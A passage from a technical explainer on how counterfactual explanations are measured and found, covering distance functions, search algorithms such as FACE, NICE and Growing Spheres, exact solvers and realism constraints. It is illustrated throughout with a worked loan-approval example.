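Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives an equivalent form, ‖*U*(*x′* − *x*)‖₂, where the matrix *U* satisfies *U*ᵀ*U* = Σ⁻¹. Multiplying by *U* stretches and tilts the space so that the data have the same spread in every direction, and the distance is then the ordinary L2 distance in that space.

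When two features have a correlation of *r* and change by *a* and *b* standard deviations, the formula reduces to √( (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²) ). Suppose income and debt have a correlation of 0.8.

| Change, in standard deviations | Scaled L2 | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 1 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Income up 1, debt up 1 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Income up 1, debt down 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

Changing income and debt together in the usual direction is now a smaller step than changing income alone, so this function doesn't favour sparsity. Raising income while lowering debt is the most distant of the three changes, though it would help a loan applicant most. This ranking is defensible if the goal is plausibility, since few applicants have both a high income and a low debt. It is doubtful as a measure of effort, because we can't infer from a correlation across many people what happens to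 one person's debt after a raise.

Mahalanobis distance needs enough data to estimate the correlation between every pair of features, and it breaks down if one feature is an exact combination of others. It also summarises the data with a single oval, so it can't detect a gap in the middle. A method called DACE therefore adds a penalty for outliers. According to *FOCUS* (2019), which compares its own method with DACE, DACE minimises the squared Mahalanobis distance plus λ times a local outlier factor, a score that compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are. A larger λ gives more weight to avoiding outliers.

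### Percentiles as a measure of effort

Someone who plans to reapply for a loan wants to know which change would take the least effort. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, proposed to estimate this from a feature's percentiles. Let *Qᵢ*(*v*) be the share of the relevant population whose value on feature *i* is at or below *v*. Their maximum percentile shift is

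cost(*x*, *x′*) = maxᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*x′ᵢ*) − *Qᵢ*(*xᵢ*)|

If an income of 30 is at the 40th percentile of applicants and 38 is at the 60th, candidate B has a distance of 0.20. If the three changes in D cross 5%, 8% and 13% of applicants, D has a distance of 0.13, the largest of the three shifts, and is nearer than B. Adding the shifts would give D a distance of 0.26, and B would be nearer again.

Percentiles do not depend on units, and they reflect how the population is distributed. They also give a lender an easily understood way to audit a model. If the smallest change that would get a refused applicant approved measures 0.25, then every change that leads to approval moves the applicant up or down past at least a quarter of the population on some feature. The search can exclude changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger, before it compares the rest.

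The plain shift has a defect at the extremes, where few people are spread over a wide range of values. Doubling an income of 200 might take someone from the 99th percentile to the 99.6th, a shift of only 0.006, while an ordinary raise from the 50th to the 60th counts as 0.10. Ustun and colleagues offered a second function that adds up logarithms:

cost(*x*, *x′*) = Σᵢ |log( (1 − *Qᵢ*(*x′ᵢ*)) / (1 − *Qᵢ*(*xᵢ*)) )|

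The doubled income is now at a distance of log(0.01/0.004) = 0.92, and the ordinary raise is at log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. This measure increases distances only near the top of the distribution. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) uses a symmetrical version that also increases them near the bottom.

Unless an expert supplies other weights, all these measures treat ten percentiles of income as being as hard to gain as ten percentiles of anything else. The percentile gap between two values depends on how many people fall between them. That may be a fair guide to difficulty where people compete, as they do for well-paid jobs. It is a poorer guide for debt, because an applicant with savings could go from a debt of 12 to 8 in an afternoon, however many other applicants had debts in between.

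### Paths through the data

A change can also be hard because nothing lies between the start and the end. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *FACE*, give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who learn that they should double their salaries, which may be hard to do without first acquiring skills. They wanted counterfactuals that a person could reach by a series of realistic steps. Their main figure shows four candidates for one original point:

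- the nearest by L2, in a region with almost no data;
- a point that the model classifies with a wide margin, also in an empty region;
- a point among plenty of data, but with a gap between it and the original;
- a point among plenty of data that is farther away in a straight line, but that a chain of similar cases connects to the original.

Poyiadzi and colleagues argue for a measure of closeness that accounts for how dense the data is around a counterfactual. Nobody in the data resembles a counterfactual in an empty region, and classifiers tend to be less reliable there. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that a borrower who followed advice based on such a counterfactual might get the loan and then default.

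FACE turns this argument into a distance as follows. It treats every case in the data as a point in a network and joins two cases if they are within a chosen distance ε of each other. The user can forbid particular steps, such as a change of sex. In one version, the length of the link between cases *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* is

*wᵢⱼ* = −log( *p̂*((*xᵢ* + *xⱼ*)/2) ) × ‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖

where *p̂* estimates how dense the data are at the midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. A step of length 1 through a region with density 0.5 costs 0.69, while the same step at density 0.01 costs 4.6. Six steps through the dense region are therefore shorter than one through the sparse region. The program keeps only targets that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in dense enough regions, and then uses a standard route-finding algorithm to get the shortest path to one of them.

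The counterfactual that FACE finds depends heavily on ε. On artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues found no counterfactual when ε was 0.25, a good one when it was 0.5, and a bad one when it was 2. A small ε breaks the network into pieces, and a large one allows jumps across gaps that the method should avoid. They also ran FACE on handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a smooth series of other zeros. Neither demonstration tested whether people could follow the paths, and Poyiadzi and colleagues left a comparison with real changes to future work.

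Each stop on a FACE path is a different person, so the path doesn't show that any one person has moved along it. A lender's files may contain applicants at every income from 30 to 45 even if no single applicant's income ever rose across that range. Records that follow the same people over time would be better evidence of which changes people can make, but FACE doesn't require them, and most lenders' training data may not contain them.

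FACE needs a large set of cases, and it works poorly for unusual people. *DCFO* (2025), which explains why a detector has flagged a case as an outlier, reports that FACE found no valid counterfactuals in that setting, partly because outliers are typically isolated, with no dense path leading away from them. An applicant with a rare combination of circumstances could have the same problem. FACE also returns a real person's record as the counterfactual. Asael and colleagues point out that using Alice's data to explain Bob's result may infringe her privacy.

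Domnich and Vicente (2024), in *Enhancing Counterfactual Explanation Search with Diffusion Distance and Directional Coherence*, object that a single shortest path is sensitive to noise. A few stray cases can form a bridge across a gap, and the shortest path will take it. They use diffusion distance, which depends on all the paths between two points. Imagine a walker who hops at random from case to case, usually to a close neighbour. The distance between *x* and *y* after *t* hops is

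*D*(*x*, *y*; *t*)² = Σ_z ( *pₜ*(*x*|*z*) − *pₜ*(*y*|*z*) )² / φ₀(*z*)

Here *pₜ*(*x*|*z*) is the probability that a walker who starts at *z* is at *x* after *t* hops, and φ₀(*z*) is the share of time the walker spends at *z* in the long run. The sum runs over every starting point *z*. Two cases are close if a walker is about equally likely to end up at either one, wherever the walk began. Two points on opposite sides of a thin bridge are far apart, even if the straight line between them is short, because few walks cross the bridge.

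In tests on diabetes data, a search that used diffusion distance found counterfactuals at an average diffusion distance of 0.38, against 0.72 for the same search with MAD-scaled L1. By the L1 measure, they were almost four times as far away, at 1.11 against 0.29. Each version did better on the distance it was minimising, as expected, but this doesn't establish that either set was more useful. On breast cancer data, the diffusion version did worse even on diffusion distance, averaging 2.87 against 2.62 for the L1 version. Domnich and Vicente attribute this to a conflict with another term in their objective, which rewards changing each feature in the direction that would help by itself.

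Diffusion distance requires a dataset large enough to show where the gaps are, and someone has to choose how many neighbours each case has. It doesn't apply to categories, so Domnich and Vicente counted changes for those instead. It is also hard to explain to the person who gets the result, because an applicant can't check a claim about random walks through other people's files the way they can check that 38 is 8 more than 30.

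### Images and text

For a photograph, the features are pixels, and adding up pixel differences is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a picture of a striped shirt sideways by the width of one stripe changes many pixels, but the picture looks much the same. Domnich notes that a search using only a target class and a distance tends to produce the kind of invisible change that fools image classifiers, which meets the mathematical criteria without explaining anything.

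Many methods therefore measure distance in a learned representation. They train a network to compress images into short lists of numbers, and compare the lists:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x′*)‖

where *E* is the part of the network that does the compressing. The hope is that nearby lists correspond to images that share the same content. This requires a large collection of similar images, and the distance is only as good as the network. Domnich warns that a search through the compressed lists can still leave the region that the network learned, and then the result no longer looks like a real image.

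Perceptual distances are designed to match human judgment more closely. The best known, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares the activity that two images produce inside a neural network. The weight given to each part of that activity was fitted to thousands of answers from people who had to pick which of two altered images looked more like the original. These answers are direct evidence about what looks similar, which the other distances lack. But a counterfactual that looks similar to the original may not explain the classification better. Domnich describes a method that explains why a model classed a bird as a sparrow and not a robin by pasting in the head of a robin from another photograph. The edit is informative partly because it is easy to see, which also means it is not especially near by a perceptual measure.

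Text raises a similar conflict between form and meaning. The edit distance between two sentences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. A program finds it by building up from the beginnings of the sentences. If *D*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the first *i* words of one and the first *j* words of the other, then

*D*(*i*, *j*) = min{ *D*(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j*−1) + 1, *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *c* }

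where *c* is 0 if word *i* and word *j* are the same and 1 if they differ. The starting values are *D*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. It needs no data at all, and a small edit distance means that a reader can quickly spot what changed. But suppose a loan application includes the sentence "I have never missed a payment". Deleting "never" gives a distance of 1 and reverses the meaning. "I have always paid on time" says nearly the same thing as the original, at a distance of 4.

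To capture meaning, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to pieces of text. A common measure is the cosine distance between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine distance between two texts is 0 when their embeddings, which are lists of numbers, point in the same direction. It is used to measure closeness in meaning because models learn to give similar embeddings to texts that appear in similar contexts. Opposites often appear in similar contexts too, so "approved" and "refused" may end up closer together than a reader would expect. The result also depends on which model supplied the embeddings. If a rewritten sentence keeps the meaning but replaces every word, it is hard to see which difference changed the output, so the cruder edit distance may well be better for understanding a decision.

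### Weights from the person concerned

All of these functions give the same distance to everyone. Yet one applicant may have savings and no hope of a raise, while another expects a promotion and has nothing to pay off a debt with. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a weighted distance that can differ from person to person, and they tested it in a user study:

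*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σᵢ *wᵢ* |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| / rangeᵢ

A larger weight *wᵢ* means that this person finds feature *i* harder to change. Weights can easily reverse the order of counterfactuals by distance. With weights of 3 for income, 0.5 for debt and 1 for years applied to the MAD-scaled changes in the first table, the distances become 2.4 for B, 1.0 for C and 1.48 for D. C is now the nearest, and B, previously the nearest, is the farthest.

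People can't readily state such weights as numbers, so Choudhury and colleagues infer them from choices, following a proposal by the computer scientists Rawal and Lakkaraju. Each person sees pairs of counterfactuals and picks the one they would rather act on. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into scores, then gives every feature a score β such that

P(prefers to change *i* over *j*) = exp(β*ᵢ*) / ( exp(β*ᵢ*) + exp(β*ⱼ*) )

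and the weight is *wᵢ* = −β*ᵢ*. If someone would rather change income than debt three times out of four, the score for income is higher by log 3, or about 1.1.

The last step doesn't fully determine the weights. Choices determine only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of them fits the data equally well. If income scores 1.1 and debt scores 0, their weights are −1.1 and 0, and a bigger raise would count as a shorter distance. Adding 2 to both weights gives 0.9 and 2, which weighs debt more than twice as heavily as income. Adding 10 instead gives 8.9 and 10, which are nearly equal. The nearest counterfactual may depend on which constant is added, even though the person's choices are the same, so some further convention has to fix the constant.

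Collecting the choices also takes the person's time. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) describes a way to simulate costs instead. The method multiplies a percentile shift by 1 − *p*, where *p* is a preference score for changing that feature, and sets the cost to infinity for features that the user can't change. Percentiles have no meaning for categories without an order, so the method draws their average cost at random between 0 and 1. Random costs avoid assuming knowledge we don't have, but they don't measure any actual applicant's costs.

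Personal weights come closest to what a person planning to reapply would mean by "near". They also change the meaning of the nearness hypothesis. If the weights are fitted to someone's choices among counterfactuals, that person will prefer the nearer ones partly by construction. This preference is a finding only if the weights also predict choices that weren't used to fit them.

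## How the search for the nearest counterfactual works

The distance function determines which counterfactual is nearest, but a program still has to find it by minimising *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*. Distance is easy to compute for any candidate. The condition on the output is harder to handle, because a classifier's output stays at "refuse" until the input crosses the decision boundary and doesn't indicate how far away the boundary is. Most classifiers compute a numerical score before they return a class, though, and a program that can read the score can tell whether a change has helped.

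### Replacing the condition with a penalty

Wachter and colleagues turned the condition into a penalty for missing a target score:

min over *x′*, max over λ: λ (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The function *f* returns the score, and *y′* is the target score. The weight λ multiplies the prediction term, so raising it penalizes missing the target more heavily relative to distance. Other papers apply weights differently. Asael and colleagues, for example, put a weight on the distance, so a larger weight brings the counterfactual closer to the original.

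In practice, the program solves for *x′* with a small λ, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. The table shows the results for the loan rule, with L1 distance divided by the MAD and a target of 20.

| λ | Suggested income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 37 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 37.99 | 19.99 |

At the lowest weight, any move adds more to the distance penalty than it removes from the penalty for missing the target, so the search returns the original applicant unchanged. Higher weights close most of the gap but never all of it, because near the target a further move reduces the weighted squared miss by less than it adds to the distance penalty. The lender would refuse all four results. A simple remedy is to aim slightly past the threshold. With a target of 20.1 and λ at 0.5, the suggested income is exactly 38.

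Wachter and colleagues ran this search with ordinary training software. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the network's internal weights, while the search holds those weights fixed and adjusts the input. For the law students, whose target was an average predicted grade (a score of 0), the MAD-scaled distance gave these results:

| Predicted score | Grade average | LSAT | Race | Counterfactual |
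|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1 | 39.0 | White | LSAT 34.0 |
| 0.54 | 3.7 | 48.0 | White | LSAT 32.4 |
| −0.77 | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black | LSAT 33.5 and white |
| −0.83 | 2.4 | 28.5 | Black | LSAT 35.8 and white |
| −0.57 | 2.7 | 18.3 | White | LSAT 34.9 |

The first two students had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals lower their test scores. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search proposed meaningless values such as 0.1. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual. For both black students, the closer counterfactual changed their race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Such a counterfactual is useful for contesting a decision but not as advice.

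They also applied the method to a network that predicts diabetes risk from eight variables, with a target risk of 0.5. One woman's counterfactual was a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and a two-hour insulin level of 160.5, which would give a risk of 0.51. The result can miss the target slightly because the method only penalizes the difference.

### Solving the loan rule by hand

Finding the nearest counterfactual for a linear rule doesn't require a search. The loan rule's weights for income, debt and years in the job are *w* = (1, −2, 3). The applicant is 8 points short, so a change δ closes the gap exactly when *w* · δ = 8.

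Under L2, the shortest route to a plane is perpendicular to it, and *w* points in that direction. Moving by *t* times *w* gains *t*(1 + 4 + 9) = 14*t* points, so *t* has to be 8/14. The nearest counterfactual therefore changes the applicant by

(8/14) × (1, −2, 3) ≈ (+0.57, −1.14, +1.71)

at a distance of 8/√14, or about 2.14.

Under L1, the nearest counterfactual adds 2.67 years in the job and changes nothing else, because years add the most points per unit of distance. Gaining one point takes 1 unit of distance through income, 1/2 through debt and 1/3 through years. Dividing by the MADs (10 for income, 2 for debt and 2 for years) changes these distances to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.17. Income now takes the least distance per point, so the nearest counterfactual raises income by 8, at a distance of 0.8.

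L1 concentrates the change in one feature because each extra unit of change to a feature adds the same distance, however much that feature has already changed. Under L2, the first small change to a feature adds almost no distance and later changes add more, so spreading the change across features reduces the total. Suppose we start with 2.67 extra years, then get one of the 8 points by changing debt instead. The change is now 2.33 years and half a unit of debt. The L1 distance rises from 2.67 to 2.83, but the L2 distance falls from 2.67 to 2.39. Further swaps keep reducing the L2 distance until each feature's change is proportional to its weight.

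*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. The smallest distance is the shortfall divided by a measure of the size of *w*. That measure is the length of *w* for L2 (√14), its largest absolute entry for L1 (3), and the sum of its absolute entries for L∞ (6). The formula is also useful for the many neural networks built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, and the formula gives the right boundary point as long as the path to it stays inside one region.

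### Starting from a real case

The simplest method for other models is to search past cases for the closest one with a different output, known as the nearest unlike neighbour. Google's What-If Tool does this. The method requires one distance calculation per case and no knowledge of how the model works, and the result is always a real record. But a nearer counterfactual may exist that isn't among the recorded cases, and *NICE* reports that nearest unlike neighbours tend to lie far from the original.

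The algorithm in *NICE* starts from a neighbour of this kind that the model classified correctly, and improves on it. It copies the neighbour's values into the original input, one feature at a time, until the output flips. At each step it tries every remaining feature and keeps the best change.

Suppose the nearest approved applicant has an income of 37, a debt of 9 and 3 years in the job, for a score of 28. NICE uses range-scaled distance, and with ranges of 40, 40 and 20, this neighbour is at a distance of 0.30. One version of NICE favours sparsity by copying the neighbour's values one at a time, choosing the one that improves the score most. Copying the income gives a score of 19, against 18 for the debt and 15 for the years, so NICE copies the income first. The lender would still refuse, so NICE also copies the debt, which gives a score of 25 and an approval at a distance of 0.25.

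Another version chooses the largest gain per unit of distance. It copies the debt and then the years, and reaches 21 points at a distance of 0.125. Both answers are closer than the neighbour, but neither is the nearest counterfactual, which is a debt of 8 at a distance of 0.10. NICE can't produce a debt of 8 because that value is in neither record. It always returns a valid counterfactual, because if every smaller set of copies fails, it returns the neighbour itself.

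*NICE* describes Keane and Smyth's method, which reuses past cases in another way. They look for pairs of cases in the data that got different outputs and differ in only one or two features. For a new case, they find the closest such pair and change only the features that differ within it.

### Sampling outwards

A person outside the company may have neither its data nor its model, only a way to submit inputs and see the outputs. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed an algorithm called Growing Spheres for this situation. It works as follows:

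1. Generate random points in a small ball around the original input and get the model's output for each.
2. If any output differs from the original's, halve the radius and try again, until the ball contains no counterfactuals.
3. Sample in a thin shell around the ball, then in the next shell out, and so on, until a counterfactual turns up.
4. Take the closest one found, and undo its smallest change. Keep undoing changes, from the smallest up, until the next one would restore the original output.

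In one experiment, Laugel and colleagues explained why a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, had predicted that a news article would not be popular. They sampled 10,000 points per shell. The final explanation changed two of the article's 58 features, both about how often people had shared related material.

The last step works well when many of the random changes are irrelevant to the output. It does little for our loan applicant, because the closest point in L2 distance lies on the decision boundary and all three of its changes help. Undoing even the smallest one leads to a refusal. As the sampling gets better at finding the nearest point, the last step has less left to simplify.

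Sampling also gets harder with more features, because a region of counterfactuals can fill so little of a shell that thousands of random points miss it. *ACE* (2025) reduces the number of queries by using the model's outputs so far to build a statistical estimate of the boundary. In an example with two features, it needed 14 queries, compared with 501 for Growing Spheres. The counterfactual ACE found was about 15% farther away (0.68 against 0.592), but it changed only one feature instead of both.

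The same procedure can run on a compressed version of the data. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) samples in shells around a learned code for the input, then translates the sampled codes back into ordinary features. The counterfactual whose code is nearest to the input's may not be the nearest when distance is measured in the original units, such as pounds and years.

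### Following the gradient, and getting stuck

A program with access to the inside of a neural network can calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. One calculation covers every feature, so this is much more efficient than random sampling. The method needs a score that changes smoothly, but a random forest's score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

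Even when the score is smooth, the search can miss the nearest counterfactual. Another lender's model might give a score that falls as debt rises to 12.5 and then climbs again, perhaps because the few applicants with larger debts in the training data were wealthy. Suppose this model approves debts up to 8 and debts of 13 or more. For an applicant who owes 12, the nearest counterfactual is a debt of 13. But at 12 the score improves as debt goes down, so a gradient search moves down and stops at 8. Any small step from there either loses the approval or adds distance. The search has reached a local minimum, a point better than everything around it but not the best overall.

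This wrong answer is better for an applicant who wants to reapply, since few people should borrow more to get a loan. They would learn more from the 13 if they wanted to contest the decision, because it exposes a flaw in the model.

Wachter and colleagues dealt with local minima by starting the search from several random points and keeping the best result. They also suggested using the other results as a set of diverse counterfactuals. More restarts make the search less likely to miss the nearest counterfactual, but they can't guarantee that it finds it.

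Asael and colleagues found signs of this problem in DiCE, the method from Mothilal and colleagues, which looks for several varied counterfactuals at once. On New York property listings, their own method found counterfactuals 36–45% closer to the original than DiCE's, with about 7% less diversity, even though it must satisfy extra rules about realism. They say that DiCE overshoots. Extra rules can only remove candidates, so DiCE could hardly have done so much worse if it had found the best set.

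The errors can be much larger. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, cite cases in which approximate methods returned changes more than ten times as large as the smallest one. They add that the errors may fall unevenly, so that one applicant gets nearly minimal advice while another is told to do far more than necessary. These errors matter most for recourse. They also complicate any test of the nearness hypothesis, because the counterfactuals an experimenter calls "nearest" may not be.

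DASH, the method of Pal and colleagues, reduces the risk by exploring many regions at once. It tries changes to single features, calculates gradients at the most promising points, and uses the linear formula at each one to estimate where the boundary is. It keeps up to 16 points and runs for up to ten rounds. Finally, it moves the best counterfactual back towards the original until it is only just valid. Doing this to the approved neighbour from the NICE example would give an income of 33.5, a debt of 10.5 and 2.5 years in the job, which halves the distance from 0.30 to 0.15.

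### Proving that nothing is closer

To prove that a counterfactual is the nearest, a method has to rule out every closer input. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, did this with a logic solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that none exist. They wrote the model and the distance function as formulas and used the solver to check whether any valid counterfactual lay within a distance δ.

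Repeating the question with different values of δ narrows down the distance to the nearest counterfactual. For the loan applicant, with each difference divided by the feature's range, the solver would find a counterfactual within 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. It would then prove that there is none within 0.0625 or 0.094, and find one within 0.109. These six questions place the nearest counterfactual between 0.094 and 0.109, and the true distance is 0.10. Each question halves the gap, so ten are enough to get within 0.001. Karimi and colleagues can therefore report both a counterfactual and a distance below which none exists.

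Integer programming also finds the nearest counterfactual, by optimising directly over yes-or-no choices. It suits groups of decision trees because a tree only compares features with fixed thresholds. If the trees split income only at 25, 34 and 41, they treat incomes of 35 and 40 identically. The solver then has four income brackets to consider. For someone earning 30, the distance to each of the other brackets is the distance to its nearest edge. The solver picks one bracket per feature and the matching leaf, or endpoint, in every tree to find the smallest distance at which the trees' total score favours the desired class.

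Khouna, Emine and colleagues compared several solvers on this problem. Their own solver uses constraint programming, which works with the brackets directly and discards combinations that can't occur. For random forests of 100 trees, its median time to a proven answer was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, do most of the computation before anyone asks for an explanation. A group of trees divides the possible inputs into boxes, each with a single output, so the nearest counterfactual is the closest point of the closest box with the desired output. Their program extracts the boxes once and stores them in a hierarchy. To answer a query, it skips whole groups of boxes that can't contain a closer counterfactual than the best found so far, and it typically finishes in milliseconds. In the worst case, however, the number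 of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the trees.

The nearest counterfactual is harder to find for neural networks. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with only 40 of them has about a trillion possible on-off patterns, although many never occur. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) used integer programming on networks that, according to Pal and colleagues, had at most about 18,000 parameters. Pal and colleagues gave exact solvers a minute per query on networks of up to eight layers, and got a proven optimum for 3,448 of 5,400 queries. DASH came within 1% of the optimum on 82.7% of those 3,448 queries, though it can't prove that its answers are that close.

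### Changing words

Exact search is infeasible for most text. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to replace three words of a 200-word review with words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and most of them produce nonsense.

David Martens and Foster Provost avoided the problem in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014) by only deleting words. They used their method, for example, to find the words that led a classifier to label a web page as "adult". The method deletes each word in turn and checks the score. If no single deletion changes the label, it keeps the most effective one and tries deleting a second word as well, and so on. When every word adds a fixed amount to the score, this finds the smallest possible set of deletions. It can fail when either of two words is enough to produce the label. Suppose a classifier labels a page as gambling if it contains "casino" or "betting". If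 the page contains both, deleting only one doesn't change the score, so the search may never try deleting them together. Wachter and colleagues also pointed out that the method can't add words.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, replaced words instead. They trained a language model to fill in blanks so that the text fits a given label. To explain a negative movie review, MiCE blanks out the words that most influence the classifier, as measured by its gradients, and generates several ways to fill them that fit the label "positive". It then checks which versions flip the classifier's output. It uses binary search to look for the smallest share of words it can blank out and still flip the output. The results read like ordinary text, which deletions often don't, but there may be a smaller edit that the language model never proposed.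 Some newer methods skip the search and prompt a language model for a counterfactual to its own answer.

| Method | Access needed | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbour | Past cases and their outputs | Valid, and nearest among past cases | One distance per case |
| NICE | Past cases and model scores | Valid, and no farther than the neighbour | At most *m*(*m* + 1)/2 more scores if *m* features differ |
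| Growing Spheres | Model outputs | Valid if it finds anything | Often thousands of outputs |
| Gradient search | Gradients | None | Many small steps for each restart |
| Logic or integer solver | The entire model | Valid and nearest, up to a set tolerance | Seconds to hours, and it may not finish |
| Word deletion | Model scores | Valid if it finds anything | One score for each set of deletions |
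| MiCE | Gradients and a trained language model | Valid if it finds anything | Training, then many rewrites per text |

### How extra requirements change the answer

If a person can't act on the nearest counterfactual, the nearest one that meets further requirements may be more useful. A strict requirement removes candidates, so the nearest one left is either the same or farther away. Under the MAD-scaled distance, the applicant's nearest counterfactual raises income by 8, at a distance of 0.8. If income can't change, the nearest one adds 2.67 years in the job, at a distance of 1.33. If the applicant can't wait either, the nearest one lowers debt by 4, at a distance of 2.0.

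Rules about how features affect each other can also change which feature the nearest counterfactual changes. Suppose the applicant can only get a raise by changing jobs, which resets their years in the job to zero. They would then need an income of 44, and the two changes together have a distance of 2.4. The nearest counterfactual is now to stay in the same job for another two years and eight months, whereas without the rule it would be to earn more.

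*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) builds such rules into the objective. It minimises the sum of five terms: the distance, a penalty for breaking rules supplied by an expert, a penalty for departing from relationships that an algorithm infers from the data, the number of changed features, and an outlier score. One expert rule is that age can't fall, and another is that if education rises, age must rise too. The second rule excludes the plain nearest counterfactual for someone who lacks only a degree, which would be the same person at the same age with the degree. But it doesn't specify how much older the person must be, so a single day would satisfy it, even though the paper gives earning a degree in two months as an example of impossible advice.

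Plausibility can also be a strict requirement. Khouna, Emine and colleagues enforced it with an isolation forest, which separates cases by random splits and treats those that split off quickly as outliers. Without this requirement, the share of their exact nearest counterfactuals that passed as plausible ranged from 18% on a dataset about seeds to 96% on one about adults' incomes. Adding the requirement made all of them pass and raised the median search time to between 9 and 43 seconds. On the breast cancer data, 22% of their counterfactuals were plausible without the requirement, compared with 26% from another exact solver. Both solvers minimised the same distance, so they probably chose differently among equally near counterfactuals.

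Asael and colleagues define realism through logical rules, most of which a program extracts from the data. In their example, a model valued a one-bedroom, one-bathroom Manhattan condo of 679 square feet at under $1 million. DiCE proposed the same condo with 1,750 square feet. One rule says that a property with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type can't have less floor space. The proposal broke this rule because the data included a condo with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and only 1,400 square feet. The closest realistic version had 704 square feet, but the model valued that at under $1 million too. The program searched again from there and found a version with three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet. By the researchers' distance function, the size of the change roughly doubled, from 1.8 to 3.5.

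Whether a counterfactual counts as realistic depends heavily on the rules. A one-bedroom condo with three bathrooms passed as realistic, but a spacious one with a single bathroom did not. Across four datasets, 56% to 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule, though some may have done so only because the data contained no similar case.

Diversity applies to a set of counterfactuals. Asael and colleagues score a set as

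(2/3) × diversity − (1/3) × average distance from the original

The diversity of two counterfactuals a distance *D* apart is 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. Without the diversity term, the best pair for the loan applicant would be an income of 38 and an income a fraction higher. With the term, pairing an income of 38 with one of 38.1 scores −0.26, pairing it with a debt of 8 scores 0.15, and pairing it with 2.67 more years in the job scores 0.24. The second counterfactual is now farther from the applicant's current situation, but the applicant learns about another feature that affects the decision and has another way to get the loan.

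However, the formula rewards any difference, including useless ones. If income is the only feature the applicant can change, the highest-scoring pair is an income of 38 and an income of 48. An applicant who knows that the lender would approve them at 38, and that more income never hurts their chances, learns nothing from the 48.

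## Mathematical results and computational tests

Proving that a counterfactual is the nearest can take a lot of computation. The best mathematical reason to do so is that, in a linear model, a single nearest counterfactual can be enough to work out the entire rule.

### What one counterfactual reveals

The refused applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in the job, and the L2-nearest counterfactual changes these by δ ≈ (0.57, −1.14, 1.71). Suppose an observer sees this pair and knows that the rule is linear, but doesn't know the weights *w* or the threshold. Any change that just reaches approval has to gain the missing points, so *w* · δ = 8. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

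*w* · δ ≤ ‖*w*‖ ‖δ‖

with equality only when δ points in the same direction as *w*. The shortest possible change therefore has length 8/‖*w*‖ and is a multiple of *w*, so the observer can use the change itself as the weights:

0.57 × income − 1.14 × debt + 1.71 × years

The nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary, so its score under these weights, about 11.43, is the threshold. Dividing the weights and the threshold by 0.57 recovers the lender's rule, income − 2 × debt + 3 × years ≥ 20, and the observer can use it to predict the decision on every applicant.

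Candidate E, with an income of 45, a debt of 9 and 5 years in the job, shows only that the lender would approve an applicant with exactly those values. The rules "approve if income is at least 40" and "approve if debt is at most 10" would fit the pair equally well.

The derivation needs exact numbers. If the lender rounds the counterfactual to an income of 31, a debt of 11 and 4 years in the job, the change becomes (1, −1, 2), and the observer infers the rule income − debt + 2 × years ≥ 28. That rule would approve someone with an income of 40, a debt of 18 and 3 years, whose real score is only 13. The observer must also know how the lender scaled the distance. If the lender divides each difference by the feature's spread before squaring it, each change is proportional to the feature's weight times the square of its spread.

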